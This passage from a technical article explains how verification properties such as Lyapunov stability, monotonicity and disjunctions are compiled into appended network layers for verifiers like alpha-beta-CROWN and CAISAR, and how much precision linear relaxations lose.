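| True range | −0.0090 | −0.0003 |

With separate ranges, the errors would appear larger than the flow itself at the lower end. But the linear bounds remain functions of θ, so most of the sine cancels against the prediction.

### Proving that a controller is stable

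The energy-like function V from the first section is called a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the machine's resting state and positive elsewhere, so the machine settles down if V falls at every time step. With f for the model that computes the next state, the condition is

F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, controller(x))) > 0.

F is a single graph. The state x feeds V, the controller and f. The controller's action also feeds f, and the next state feeds a second copy of V.

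As a small example, suppose the next state is 1.2·x + u, where u is the controller's action. Without control, x grows by 20% at each step. With u = −0.5·x, the next state is 0.7·x. Let V(x) = |x|, computed with the same two ReLUs as in the running example. Then F(x) = 0.3·|x|.

1. In the second copy of V, both neurons have inputs between −0.7 and 0.7. Their upper lines add up to 0.7.
2. In the first copy, lower lines with equal slopes add up to 0.
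3. The bound is F ≥ −0.7, and the verdict is "unknown".
4. A cut at x = 0 makes all four neurons stable. The bound on each half is then 0, the true minimum.

But even the exact minimum isn't positive, because V cannot fall any further once the machine is at rest. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance in one example and leave out a small region around the resting state in another. The following code leaves out states where V is below 0.1, using a maximum for the "or":

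```python
import torch
import torch.nn as nn
from abcrown import ABCrownSolver, IOConstraints, input_vars, output_vars

def V(x):
    return torch.relu(x) + torch.relu(-x)     # energy, here |x|

class EnergyDrop(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        u = -0.5 * x                          # controller
        x_next = 1.2 * x + u                  # machine
        drop = V(x) - V(x_next)
        near_rest = 0.1 - V(x)
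        return torch.maximum(drop, near_rest)

x, F = input_vars(1), output_vars(1)
solver = ABCrownSolver(EnergyDrop(), x, F)
result = solver.verify(constraints=IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x, output_vars=F,
    input_constraints=(x >= -1.0) & (x <= 1.0),
    output_constraints=(F[0] > 0.0)))
print(result.status)        # verified, falsified or unknown
```

The minimum of this F is 0.023, at |x| = 0.077. A proof shows that the machine reaches states with V below 0.1, but not that it comes to rest exactly at zero. The interface accepts only < and > in output conditions. The graph must return a single tensor, so to use several quantities, the user joins them into one output.

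### Conditions that hold in only part of the box

A real controller usually stabilises a machine only from some starting states, for example those with V below a level ρ. This set is rarely a box, and V may rise elsewhere in the box. Li and colleagues therefore check the following for every x in the box:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V falls by at least a fraction κ, and the next state is still in the box.

The check must require the next state to be in the box, because otherwise the machine could jump to a state that the proof does not cover. With this requirement, if the machine starts in the box with V below ρ, the check guarantees that the next state is also in the box and has a lower V. The same argument then applies to every later state.

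With two state variables, staying in the box requires four inequalities, and the fall in V is a fifth condition. All five must hold unless V(x) ≥ ρ. This is equivalent to five "or" statements, each pairing one condition with V(x) ≥ ρ, which the verifier can prove separately.

alpha-beta-CROWN does not need an appended maximum for these "or"s, because the splitting it already does serves the same purpose. It bounds each alternative separately and counts a sub-box as proved once one of them has a positive lower bound. In the earlier example, where y2 or y3 must stay below 0.6, splitting the box at zero is enough, because each half then has one alternative that always holds.

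If the machine's model describes continuous motion, V must decrease along the direction of motion, so the condition involves V's gradient. The user writes this gradient with an operator called JacobianOP, and auto_LiRPA adds nodes that compute it by the chain rule to the graph, then bounds them like any other nodes.

The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports only one speed comparison, from a flight task with a two-dimensional quadrotor. A controller trained to improve the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Clip-and-Verify, a new technique in alpha-beta-CROWN, cut both the problem size and the total running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. It discards parts of the input region that cannot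 contain a counterexample. These gains come from changes to training and search, not to the encoding.

The proof applies to the model f in the graph, which may differ from the real machine. In the competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark, f is a small ReLU network trained to approximate a quadrotor's equations of motion. This removes the trigonometric functions, so more tools can handle the problem. But the proof doesn't apply to the original equations unless someone also bounds the approximation error.

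### Conditions over several time steps

If the number of steps is fixed, the same method can express formulas of temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The user chains one copy of the controller and of f for each step. "Always within ten steps" becomes a minimum over the ten states, and "eventually" becomes a maximum. In the example above, starting from x = 1, |x| falls to 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343 after one, two and three steps, so the condition that |x| drops below 0.5 within three steps holds.

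The graph grows with every step, and each copy adds its relaxations to those of the previous ones. A condition without a time limit would need infinitely many copies. A Lyapunov function avoids this because a proof about one step covers all later ones.

### Two networks side by side

A monotonicity property compares a network's outputs at two inputs and requires that a larger input never produces a smaller output. NN4Sys, a benchmark with networks for databases and video streaming, includes such properties, for example for a network that estimates how many records match a database query.

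To compile this property, the user runs two copies of the network with the same weights. The condition x′ ≥ x does not describe a box in x and x′, but x′ = x + δ with δ ≥ 0 does describe one in x and δ. For the score y2 = ReLU(x), with δ between 0 and 1, the compiled network computes

F = ReLU(x + δ) − ReLU(x).

F is never negative. The best bound from one backward pass uses slope 0.5 for the first ReLU:

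F ≥ 0.5·(x + δ) − (x + 1)/2 = 0.5·δ − 0.5,

which is −0.5 at δ = 0. After a cut at x = 0, the bound is 0 on both halves. Since equal inputs give equal outputs, F can never be strictly positive everywhere. A tool that proves only strict inequalities needs a tolerance, such as F + 0.001 > 0, and the compiled property then permits decreases of up to 0.001.

A tool can avoid the loss in the first bound by using the fact that a ReLU's output rises by between 0 and δ when its input rises by δ. It can then prove F ≥ 0 without splitting. This requires matching each neuron in one copy to its counterpart in the other, but an ordinary merged graph contains both copies without marking them as copies.

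An equivalence property compares the outputs g1 and g2 of two different networks on the same input x. For example, developers may want to prove that the output of a network with rounded weights stays within a distance d of the original's. The appended layer computes d − (g1 − g2) and d + (g1 − g2), which must both be positive.

Li and colleagues also use two copies of the model to prove contraction, meaning that two trajectories of a machine move closer together with every step. Their graph takes a state x and a small displacement δ, runs the model on x and x + δ, and compares the distance between the results with the original distance. At δ = 0 both distances are zero, so the same problem with strict inequalities arises.

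Some systems of several networks are harder to encode as a single network. For example, a learned database index can be a tree of networks, in which one network's output determines which network runs next. Verifiers did not conveniently support this switch, so NN4Sys uses a single larger network trained to replace the tree. A proof about the replacement does not apply to the original index.

### CAISAR builds the graph automatically

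*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates many of these constructions. The user writes a formula in WhyML, a language that can load several networks, apply them to vectors and do arithmetic on the results. CAISAR finds the parts of the formula that cannot be written in VNN-LIB and turns them into graph nodes. It then passes the new network and the simpler property that remains to an existing verifier.

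One of their examples is the condition

nn2(nn1(x1), x1 + ε) + nn1(x0) > 0,

where nn1 takes one input and nn2 takes two. CAISAR compiles it as follows:

1. It collects x0, x1 and ε into one input vector and adds nodes that pick out each entry.
2. It inserts a copy of nn1 for x0 and another for x1.
3. An addition node computes x1 + ε.
4. A concatenation node joins nn1(x1) and x1 + ε to form the input of nn2.
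5. A final addition node adds nn1(x0) to the output of nn2.

The result is a single network nn3 with the condition nn3(x0, x1, ε) > 0, which has the form that verifiers accept.

CAISAR can also insert unit conversions. The aircraft networks described in the first section take scaled inputs and return scaled scores, but experts state the property in feet and unscaled scores. The unscaled score is the network's output multiplied by about 373.95, plus 7.52, so the limit of 1,500 corresponds to 3.991 in the network's units. The user writes the conversion once in the specification, and the compiled network applies it.

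Alberti and colleagues tested how this conversion affects verifiers on ten aircraft properties. The verifier PyRAT settled six properties in their original scaled form, but only two with the conversions in the graph, and it ran out of time on the other eight. The verifier nnenum was barely slower with the conversions and gave the same answers on seven properties, but it crashed on the other three because of a bug in how it reads network files. With the conversions, Marabou's Python interface reported counterexamples to four properties that are true, and it did so for one of these even in its original scaled form.

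Alberti and colleagues attribute PyRAT's slowdown to the way CAISAR splits the input into single numbers and handles each with its own nodes, while verifiers are optimised for large tensors. The mathematics of the property does not cause the slowdown, because scaling is linear and can merge into the network's first layer just as the specification matrix merges into the last. Simplifying the graph before verification could probably remove much of the overhead.

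Properties involving two networks were even harder to verify. Alberti and colleagues tested whether the outputs of two networks always agree to within 0.125 when their five inputs are between 0 and 1, and every verifier ran out of time. In another test, they fed the output of one network into a second. Marabou's Python interface reported within an hour that the property was invalid, while nnenum and PyRAT reached no verdict in that time.

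CAISAR uses only simple arithmetic. ONNX has an if-then-else operator, but CAISAR does not use it because few verifiers support it. Benchmarks that involve sines and cosines, such as ml4acopf, still need layers written by hand.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can state

Matthew Daggitt announced the release of VNN-LIB 2.0 on Google Groups' *vnn-list* in December 2025, and the competition adopted it the following year. The new version lets users write several of the properties above without appended layers. After a line with the version number, a file for the monotonicity example looks like this:

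```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A real [1,1])
  (declare-output B real [1,3]))

(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  X real [1,1])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))

(assert (>= A[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= A[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,0] A[0,0]))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 2.0))
(assert (> B[0,1] Y[0,1]))
```

As before, the file describes a counterexample, here a larger input that gives a smaller y2. The condition X ≥ A needs no variable δ. It allows equal inputs, but these give equal outputs and so can't be counterexamples, which require y2 to strictly decrease.

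The equal-to line specifies that both declarations refer to the same network file. Roy and colleagues explain that a solver can then transfer bounds from one copy to the other. The keyword isomorphic-to marks networks that have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Files can also refer to hidden layers and to several inputs or outputs of a network, and they can contain products of variables.

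According to Roy and colleagues, another disadvantage of merging networks by hand is that the verifier no longer checks the file that runs in practice. With version 2.0, the deployed networks stay unchanged.

The language still supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it has no sines, exponentials or gradients, although Roy and colleagues mention a proposal to add network derivatives. Users can work around this with the comparison ==. For example, they can put the sines of ml4acopf into a second ONNX file, declare it as another network and require its inputs to equal the outputs of the first. They can split the Lyapunov condition in the same way, declaring the controller, the machine and the two copies of V separately. This keeps the added arithmetic out of the deployed network, but somebody still has to write it as a graph.

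Ladner and colleagues list four benchmarks that exist only in version 2.0. Their report does not yet describe them, but the names suggest what each one tests:

| Benchmark | Network files | Instances | Probable subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026 | 1 | 50 | Products of variables |
| isomorphic_acasxu_2026 | 50 | 50 | Aircraft networks with the same structure and different weights |
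| monotonic_acasxu_2026 | 31 | 50 | Monotonicity of aircraft networks |
| smart_turn_multimodal_2026 | 1 | 50 | A network with several kinds of input |

Each instance has a time limit of about 100 seconds on average. The scores on these benchmarks belong with the other measured results.

### Has the translation disappeared?

Most tools probably now do the translation themselves instead of leaving it to the user. A verifier whose core can only bound numbers computed by one graph must still join the declared networks, subtract their outputs and add nodes for any products. Agate, for example, combines a network and its specification into a single model before it starts verifying. VNN-LIB 2.0 also allows a tool to declare that it accepts only one network. In the 2026 competition, tools fell back to the 1.0 file when they encountered an unsupported construct, but they could not do so for the four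 new benchmarks, which have no 1.0 file.

Moving the translation still helps because developers write and test it once, so users have fewer chances to make a sign error or forget a copy. The tool also receives information that a merged graph lacks. PyRAT's developers say they handle the new relations between inputs and networks with relational zonotopes. A zonotope describes many values in terms of shared variables, so common terms can cancel when the tool subtracts one network's output from another's.

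A language cannot tighten the bounds by itself. In the monotonicity example, a tool that ignores equal-to and bounds the two copies separately gets the same loose result of −0.5 as it would with a graph that the user merged by hand.

### One "for all" over a bounded region

Both versions of VNN-LIB describe a counterexample, so the property always begins with a single "for all inputs in the region". The condition F(x) > 0 for all x in a box has the same form.

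Some properties with several variables fit this form. "For every state and every disturbance, V falls" fits because "for every" applies to both variables. Li and colleagues add the disturbance, such as a gust of wind, to the inputs and search the larger box.

This encoding cannot express the property "for every state there is a safe action". Suppose the next state is again 1.2·x + u, and for every x in [−1, 1] some action u in [−1, 1] should bring the next state into [−0.5, 0.5]. The property holds because u = −x leads to 0.2·x. But if the user declares u as a second input, the verifier checks whether every action works, and it finds the counterexample x = 1 and u = 1, which leads to 2.2.

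The user must supply a function that chooses the action. With u = −x in the graph, F = 0.5 − |0.2·x| is at least 0.3 and the proof succeeds. With the earlier controller u = −0.5·x, the next state is 0.7·x and the check fails at x = 1. The original property is still true, so a counterexample shows only that the chosen function fails.

The graph itself can compute the value of the best action when the safety condition is linear in the action and the possible actions form a polytope (a shape with flat sides and corners). Li and colleagues consider this case. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, so they append an operation that takes the maximum over all corners. This is exact, but there are 2^m corners if each of m controls has its own upper and lower limit.

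The method is no longer exact when the condition is not linear in the action. In the example, the corners are u = −1 and u = 1. At x = 0 both take the machine out of [−0.5, 0.5], although u = 0 would keep it there. A proof based on the corners is still valid, because it relies on an action that works, but a safe action may exist even when every corner fails.

Such properties are easier to express in a logical language than to check with a tool. CAISAR's grammar includes both "for all" and "there exists", but Alberti and colleagues state that CAISAR does not directly support formulas that alternate between them. VNN-LIB has no quantifiers that a user could alternate.

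## How much precision the appended layers lose

A verifier can return "unknown" for a true property of a compiled network because of encoding error, where the compiled condition differs slightly from the original, or relaxation loss, where the computed bound is too low. Splitting reduces relaxation loss because lines fit a nonlinear operation more closely over a shorter range. It cannot reduce encoding error, which is present even at a single input.

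| Appended layer | Encoding error | Source of relaxation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Specification matrix, merged into the last layer | none | none |
| Maximum for an "or" | none | one weighting of the alternatives has to suit the whole region |
| Minimum for an "and" inside an "or" | none | the upper line of a ReLU |
| Sums and flips with parameter η | below 2η for two levels | the upper line of a ReLU, which can be far larger than η |
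| Margin test for a confidence | depends on the threshold and the number of classes | the same as for the "and" or "or" that replaces it |

### An "or" as a weighted average

The encoding of an "or" is F = max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so a backward pass replaces it with its lower line λ·(a − b), where the slope λ lies between 0 and 1. This gives

F ≥ λ·a + (1 − λ)·b.

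The slope λ of the appended ReLU is therefore a weight, and the bound is a weighted average of the two alternatives. No other linear lower bound does better, because any linear function that stays below max(a, b) on a box also stays below one of these averages there. But λ is the same for every input in the region, while the true maximum is the larger of a and b at each input. Without splitting, a proof needs one weighting whose average is positive throughout the region.

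The running network shows one condition where such a weighting exists and one where it doesn't. Take first the difference condition:

y2 is at most y3 + 0.5, or y3 is at most y2 + 0.5.

Since y2 − y3 equals x, the alternatives are a = 0.5 − x and b = 0.5 + x. Each falls to −0.5 at one end of the box. Their weighted average is 0.5 + (1 − 2λ)·x, with minimum 0.5 − |1 − 2λ|. With equal weights, the x term cancels and the average is 0.5, the true minimum of F. Any λ between 0.25 and 0.75 gives a positive minimum, which is enough for a proof.

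Standard CROWN fails to prove the condition. The input of the appended ReLU, a − b = −2x, ranges over [−2, 2], and CROWN's fixed rule picks slope 0 for a symmetric range. This leaves only the bound on b, which is −0.5. Alpha-CROWN finds a suitable slope and proves the condition without splitting.

The threshold condition looks just as easy:

y2 is at most 0.25, or y3 is at most 0.25.

The property holds at every x because one of the two scores is always zero. The true minimum of F is 0.25. The weighted average is 0.25 − λ·h1 − (1 − λ)·h2. With the upper lines for both neurons, the lower bound on this average is −0.25 − |λ − 0.5|. The bound is again highest at λ = 0.5, but there it is only −0.25, so the verdict is "unknown".

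| Lower bound on F | Difference condition | Threshold condition |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| b alone | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Tighter lines around h1 and h2 would not make the threshold condition provable, because the equally weighted average actually equals 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 at x = 1. The loss of 0.5 comes from using one weighting for both ends of the box, and it is the same for any threshold from 0 to 1. The earlier version, with 0.6 in place of 0.25, is therefore provable, with a bound of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

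*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves a lemma which implies that a much larger class of methods cannot improve on −0.25. By the lemma, a relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot return a bound above the minimum of F over the convex hull of the pairs (y2, y3) that the network can produce, even if it considers all neurons of a layer jointly. The convex hull is the smallest convex set containing these pairs. In each pair, one value is zero and the other lies between 0 and 1, so the hull is a full triangle. It includes (0.5, 0.5), where F is −0.25, so no such relaxation can return a bound above −0.25, which equal weights already reach.

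### Which split removes the loss

Splitting the box at x = 0 is enough to prove the threshold condition, because each half can use its own λ. On [0, 1], the second hidden neuron is stable at zero, so b is 0.25 and λ = 0 gives the exact bound. Likewise, on [−1, 0], a is 0.25 and λ = 1 gives the exact bound.

It might seem more direct to split the appended ReLU, since it decides which alternative counts. In the case y3 ≥ y2, F equals a, and the verifier may use the condition a − b ≥ 0. Beta-CROWN subtracts a multiple of it:

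a − β·(a − b) = (1 − β)·a + β·b.

For β between 0 and 1, these are the same weighted averages as before, and a larger β makes the bound worse. Both cases therefore give a bound of −0.25, so the split does not improve it.

y3 ≥ y2 is actually true only where x ≤ 0, and the condition holds there. But the verifier drew the upper lines of h1 and h2 for the whole box. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the range of a hidden neuron depends only on splits in earlier layers, so a split at the end of the network does not change those lines. They also prove that, with these ranges fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the bound that a linear-programming solver would find, so running the optimisation for longer cannot help either.

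| Split | Lowest bound over the resulting cases |
|---|---|
| None | −0.25 |
| Appended ReLU only | −0.25 |
| First hidden neuron only | −0.083 |
| Both hidden neurons | 0.25 |
| Input at x = 0 | 0.25 |

The third row applies to a verifier that keeps the old range for the second hidden neuron, h2. For x ≥ 0, the upper line for h2 is then still (1 − x)/2, although h2 is zero there.

A verifier could make the appended split useful by carrying it backwards. If y3 ≥ y2, the lines h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2 and h1 ≥ x require (1 − x)/2 ≥ x, so x is at most 1/3. Redrawing the upper lines over [−1, 1/3] raises the bound from −0.25 to 0. A second round shows that x is at most 1/7 and raises the bound to 0.125, which proves this case. The other case is symmetric. This method adds computation to each case, and for a network with one input, a plain cut at zero takes less computation.

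### Why linear pieces are enough for an "or"

The cut at zero worked because it made a and b linear on each half. This is a general fact, and it follows from the minimax theorem. Suppose a and b are linear functions of x on some piece of the input region, and the piece is a closed, bounded convex set. The weighted average is then linear in x for a fixed λ and linear in λ for a fixed x. Under these conditions the theorem allows the minimum and the maximum to change places:

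min over x of [max over λ of λ·a(x) + (1 − λ)·b(x)] = max over λ of [min over x of λ·a(x) + (1 − λ)·b(x)].

On the left, λ can depend on x, and the best choice puts all the weight on the larger of a and b, so the left side is the true minimum of max(a, b). On the right, the same λ applies to the whole piece, so the right side is the best bound that a single weighting can give. Because the two sides are equal, some fixed weighting loses no precision.

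The difference condition needed no split because y2 − y3 equals x on the entire box, even though y2 and y3 each bend at zero. In the threshold condition, a = 0.25 − ReLU(x) bends downwards at zero, so the theorem does not apply until the verifier splits the box there. The theorem would still apply to alternatives that bend only upwards, since it requires convexity in x, not linearity.

The argument extends to any number of alternatives. A chain of appended ReLUs computes their maximum, and its slopes can produce any set of weights that add up to 1. So once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron of the original network, suitable slopes and multipliers give the exact minimum, and the appended ReLUs never need splitting. For a pure "or", the worst-case search on a network with k unstable neurons therefore still has at most 2^k cases, however many alternatives there are.

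### Weighting the alternatives or testing them one by one

When alpha-beta-CROWN tests the alternatives of an "or" separately, as Li and colleagues do for controllers, it allows only the weights 0 and 1. It needs the same cut at zero as the weighted version for the threshold condition, but it also needs a cut for the difference condition, where the weighted version needs none.

With more inputs the difference can become large. Suppose a network passes two inputs from [−1, 1] straight to its outputs, and the condition is

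x1 is at most x2 + 0.01, or x2 is at most x1 + 0.01.

Equal weights give a bound of 0.01, which proves the property in one pass. If the verifier tests the alternatives separately, a box that straddles the diagonal x1 = x2 passes only when its shorter side is below 0.01. A search that halves the longest side of a box at each split ends with 510 sub-boxes, about half of them along the diagonal. A tolerance ten times smaller would require roughly ten times as many sub-boxes.

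Separate tests need no slope optimisation, so each sub-box takes less time. They are probably the better choice when one alternative holds by a wide margin in most of the region. An appended maximum with optimised slopes is worth trying when different alternatives hold in different parts of the region and the margins are small where one takes over from another.

The loss of precision also depends on the verifier's rule for a maximum. Some tools bound max directly, without rewriting it as a ReLU, mainly because image networks use it for pooling. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) calls linear bounds "neuron-wise tightest" if they enclose the smallest volume. For a lower bound, this means being as high as possible at the centre of the input box. A weighted average of the inputs is highest there when all the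 weight is on the input with the highest midpoint. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), which optimises the bounds for a ReLU and a pooling layer together, also uses a single input as its lower bound.

That choice is reasonable for pooling but poor for an "or". In the difference condition, both alternatives have midpoint 0.5, and either one alone gives −0.5. If a tool fixes on one input, the user can write the maximum as b + ReLU(a − b) instead, which makes the slope adjustable.

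### An "and" inside an "or"

An "and" by itself needs no minimum, since the verifier can prove its rows separately. Inside an "or" the minimum has to stay, and it brings in the other side of the relaxation:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

The ReLU now has a negative coefficient, so the pass uses its upper line, the chord. If a − b ranges over [l, u] with l below zero and u above it, the chord exceeds the ReLU most at zero, by

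−u·l/(u − l).

For the range [−2, 2] this gap is 4/4 = 1. It occurs in the running example if y2 and y3 must differ by at most 0.25. The two numbers are then 0.25 − x and 0.25 + x, and their difference is −2x. The pass gives −0.75 as the lower bound on their minimum for every x, although the true value at x = 0 is 0.25. The bound is exact at the ends of the box, where the minimum is −0.75, so it would be exact for the whole box if the condition stood alone. The gap matters when another alternative of the "or" holds at the ends and this one is needed in the middle.

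Unlike the lower line, the chord has no slope to adjust. Making the original network linear does not help either, as the next example shows. On the half [0, 1] of the running example, y2 equals x. Consider a condition that every number satisfies:

y2 lies between 0.2 and 0.8, or is at most 0.3, or is at least 0.7.

The minimum for the "and" is min(y2 − 0.2, 0.8 − y2). The true minimum of F is 0.05, at y2 = 0.25 and y2 = 0.75. The bound works out as follows:

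1. The difference of the two numbers is 2·y2 − 1, which ranges over [−1, 1]. The chord gives −0.2 for the "and" at every x.
2. The other two alternatives are 0.3 − y2 and y2 − 0.7. Their equally weighted average is also −0.2.
3. No weighting of all three does better, so the bound is −0.2 and the verdict is "unknown".

Splitting the appended ReLU inside the minimum does help here. Where y2 ≤ 0.5, the minimum equals y2 − 0.2, and averaging it with 0.3 − y2 gives 0.05. Where y2 ≥ 0.5, the minimum equals 0.8 − y2, and averaging it with y2 − 0.7 gives 0.05 again. But the ReLUs inside minimums may now need splitting too, and each can double the number of cases, so for an "or" of "and"s the translation moves part of the formula's difficulty into the search.

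### The upper line against η

The circuit of sums and flips by Afzal and colleagues has the same upper lines, but it tolerates less error from them. A chord over the range [−2, 2] can be off by 1, which is 10,000 times the circuit's η of 0.0001. A large enough margin can offset an error of that size in the max/min encoding but not in the circuit, because for an "or" of "and"s the outer ReLUs cap each signal at a value close to η, however well the property holds.

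To see this, we add a harmless requirement to both halves of the difference condition:

(y2 ≤ y3 + 0.5 and y1 ≤ 5) or (y3 ≤ y2 + 0.5 and y1 ≤ 5).

Since y1 never exceeds 1.5, the requirement changes nothing. In the max/min encoding, both inner ReLUs are stable, so the minimums reduce to 0.5 − x and 0.5 + x. Weighting these equally gives a lower bound of 0.5, which proves the property.

For the circuit, the calculation with η = 0.0001 is:

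1. The ReLUs for y1 ≤ 5 are stable at zero. The inner signals are v1 = ReLU(x − 0.5 + η) and v2 = ReLU(−x − 0.5 + η).
2. Each ReLU's input ranges over about [−1.5, 0.5]. The upper lines are close to 0.25·(1 + x) for v1 and 0.25·(1 − x) for v2.
3. The output is ReLU(1.5η − v1) + ReLU(1.5η − v2), and the verifier has to prove that it stays above η. Its true minimum is 1.5η.
4. At x = 0 both upper lines are near 0.25, far above 1.5η, so any positive slope for the outer ReLUs makes the bound negative. The best bound uses slope 0 and is 0.

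The verdict is "unknown" until the verifier cuts the box at zero.

A larger η can fix this. With η = 1, the upper lines are 0.75·(1 + x) and 0.75·(1 − x), both outer ReLUs are stable, and the output is at least 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. That exceeds η, so one pass proves the property. The proof is valid because the soundness theorem holds for every positive η. However, with a larger η the circuit may signal a violation where the property holds narrowly. A small η limits these false violations but can make proofs harder. If runs time out, a user could try a larger η for proving and a small one for finding counterexamples.

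### Multiplying out the formula

The upper lines disappear if the user multiplies out the formula before compiling it. An "or" of "and"s then becomes an "and" of "or"s, and each "or" needs only lower lines. The condition with three alternatives turns into two "or"s:

- y2 ≥ 0.2, or y2 ≤ 0.3, or y2 ≥ 0.7
- y2 ≤ 0.8, or y2 ≤ 0.3, or y2 ≥ 0.7

In the first line, equal weights on y2 − 0.2 and 0.3 − y2 give a bound of 0.05, and in the second, equal weights on 0.8 − y2 and y2 − 0.7 give the same bound. Two backward passes are therefore enough to prove what the nested version could not prove without a split. More generally, by the minimax argument, each resulting "or" has an exact bound wherever the original network is linear.

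Li and colleagues use this form for mixed formulas in alpha-beta-CROWN. DNNV's reduction also multiplies out the formula, but it replaces the maximum with a sum of ReLUs. The linear lower bounds of that sum again give a combination of the alternatives with nonnegative weights, so the sum can prove mostly the same disjunctions as a weighted maximum.

The drawback of multiplying out is the number of "or"s it produces, such as 144 for relaxed top-2 robustness with ten classes and 3,024 for top-3. Afzal and colleagues reject it for this reason and two others: information a verifier derives from one clause cannot help with another, and the verifier's code may need changes. The objection about lost information applies fully when the clauses are checked in separate runs. It is weaker within one run, because the initial ranges of the hidden neurons are the same for every clause and the verifier can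 compute them once.

| Way of posing an "or" of "and"s | Queries | Upper lines in appended layers | Shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested max and min | 1 | yes | all |
| Sums and flips | 1 | yes, and margins are capped near η | all |
| Multiplied out, one run | one list of "or"s | no | ranges of hidden neurons |
| Multiplied out, separate runs | one per "or" | no | none |

For a property with a few dozen "or"s, multiplying out within one run is probably the best choice. With thousands, the nested version may be the only practical one, and the search then has to deal with its gaps.

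### What convex relaxations can represent exactly

Several theorems limit how much a different arrangement of ReLUs can reduce the gap while computing the same minimum.

Plain intervals are limited even for networks with a single input. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that if a ReLU network has the same value at two separate inputs, as |x| does at −1 and 1, its interval bounds on some smaller box between them still include that value. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no ReLU network can therefore compute |x| so that intervals give the exact range on every box. They also cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function and any chosen error, some network approximates the function within that error and has equally accurate interval bounds. But that theorem concerns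 specially constructed networks, whereas an appended layer is added to a network that somebody else has trained.

Linear relaxations can handle |x| exactly, though the way a user writes it may matter. Baader and colleagues analyse a version of CROWN that always uses slope 0 for the lower line. Two ways of writing the same function then behave differently on [−1, 1]:

| Formula for abs(x) | Lower bound with slope 0 | Lower bound with the best slopes |
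|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 0 | 0 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − x | −1 | 0 |

They prove that every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be written as a sum of ReLUs, without an added linear term, in exactly one way that makes the slope-0 analysis exact. If the verifier keeps both lower lines, 0 and z, the choice of formula no longer matters. This is called the triangle relaxation because the two lower lines and the chord enclose a triangle. It is the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately.

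With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(a, b) in such a way that this relaxation gives exact bounds on every box. Their proof has four steps:

1. Any such network divides the plane into finitely many linear regions. Somewhere on the line a = b there is a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line.
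2. Within the neighbourhood, a network of this kind reduces to a linear function plus one multiple of ReLU(a − b), and the reduction never loosens the bounds.
3. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is b + ReLU(a − b).
4. On the unit square, the upper bound of this network is 1.5, at a = b = 1, although the maximum of two numbers up to 1 is 1.

The precision is lost in the upper bound on a maximum. An "or" needs only the lower bound, which is exact on a box whose sides vary independently. The theorem matters for an "and" inside an "or", because min(a, b) is −max(−a, −b), so a lower bound on the minimum requires an upper bound on a maximum. Rearranging the appended ReLUs cannot make that bound exact on every box, so a user has to split, multiply out or use a stronger relaxation.

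Mao and colleagues tighten the bound with a stronger relaxation. On the unit square, the chord bounds the maximum of a and b by (a + b + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. Their method considers the ReLU together with all inputs of its layer, including stable ones, and finds two upper bounds, 1 and a + b, whose average is the chord's bound. The resulting upper limit of 1 is exact, and the same method works for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1. An older multi-neuron method, k-ReLU, groups only the unstable neurons. This example has just one, so k-ReLU also returns 1.5.

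This does not extend to networks in general. Mao and colleagues prove that for any fixed convex relaxation and any size of error, there is a ReLU network for which the relaxation gives a bound that is off by more than that. The result includes relaxations that consider several layers at once, as long as they don't consider all of the network's layers together. The proof takes a network in two halves and inserts layers between them that pass their input through unchanged, until no group of layers considered together spans both halves. For the threshold condition, a relaxation of the entire compiled network would be exact, because it would include the constraint that y2 and y3 are never both positive.

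One of their positive results also uses appended layers. For any network, they add layers that clip each output to its exact range and otherwise leave it unchanged. The best relaxation that works layer by layer then gives exact bounds on the enlarged network. As they acknowledge, this method is impractical, because building the clipping layers requires the bounds that the verifier is meant to compute.

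Finally, they compare how many cases branch and bound needs when the search continues until the bounds are guaranteed to be exact. A single-neuron method must continue until every neuron is stable, while the best layer-by-layer relaxation can stop once each layer maps the current piece to a convex set. The layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. The difference may be smaller for verification, because a verifier can stop as soon as the lower bound is positive. With a pure "or", as shown above, this can happen while the appended ReLUs are still unstable.

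### Branching on exponentials, products and sines

Appended layers for confidences and physical laws contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so splitting ReLUs does not make the bounds on them exact. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which can split the input range of any nonlinear operation in the graph. GenBaB is part of alpha-beta-CROWN and has been applied to alternating-current flow in power grids, where the compiled condition contains sines and products.

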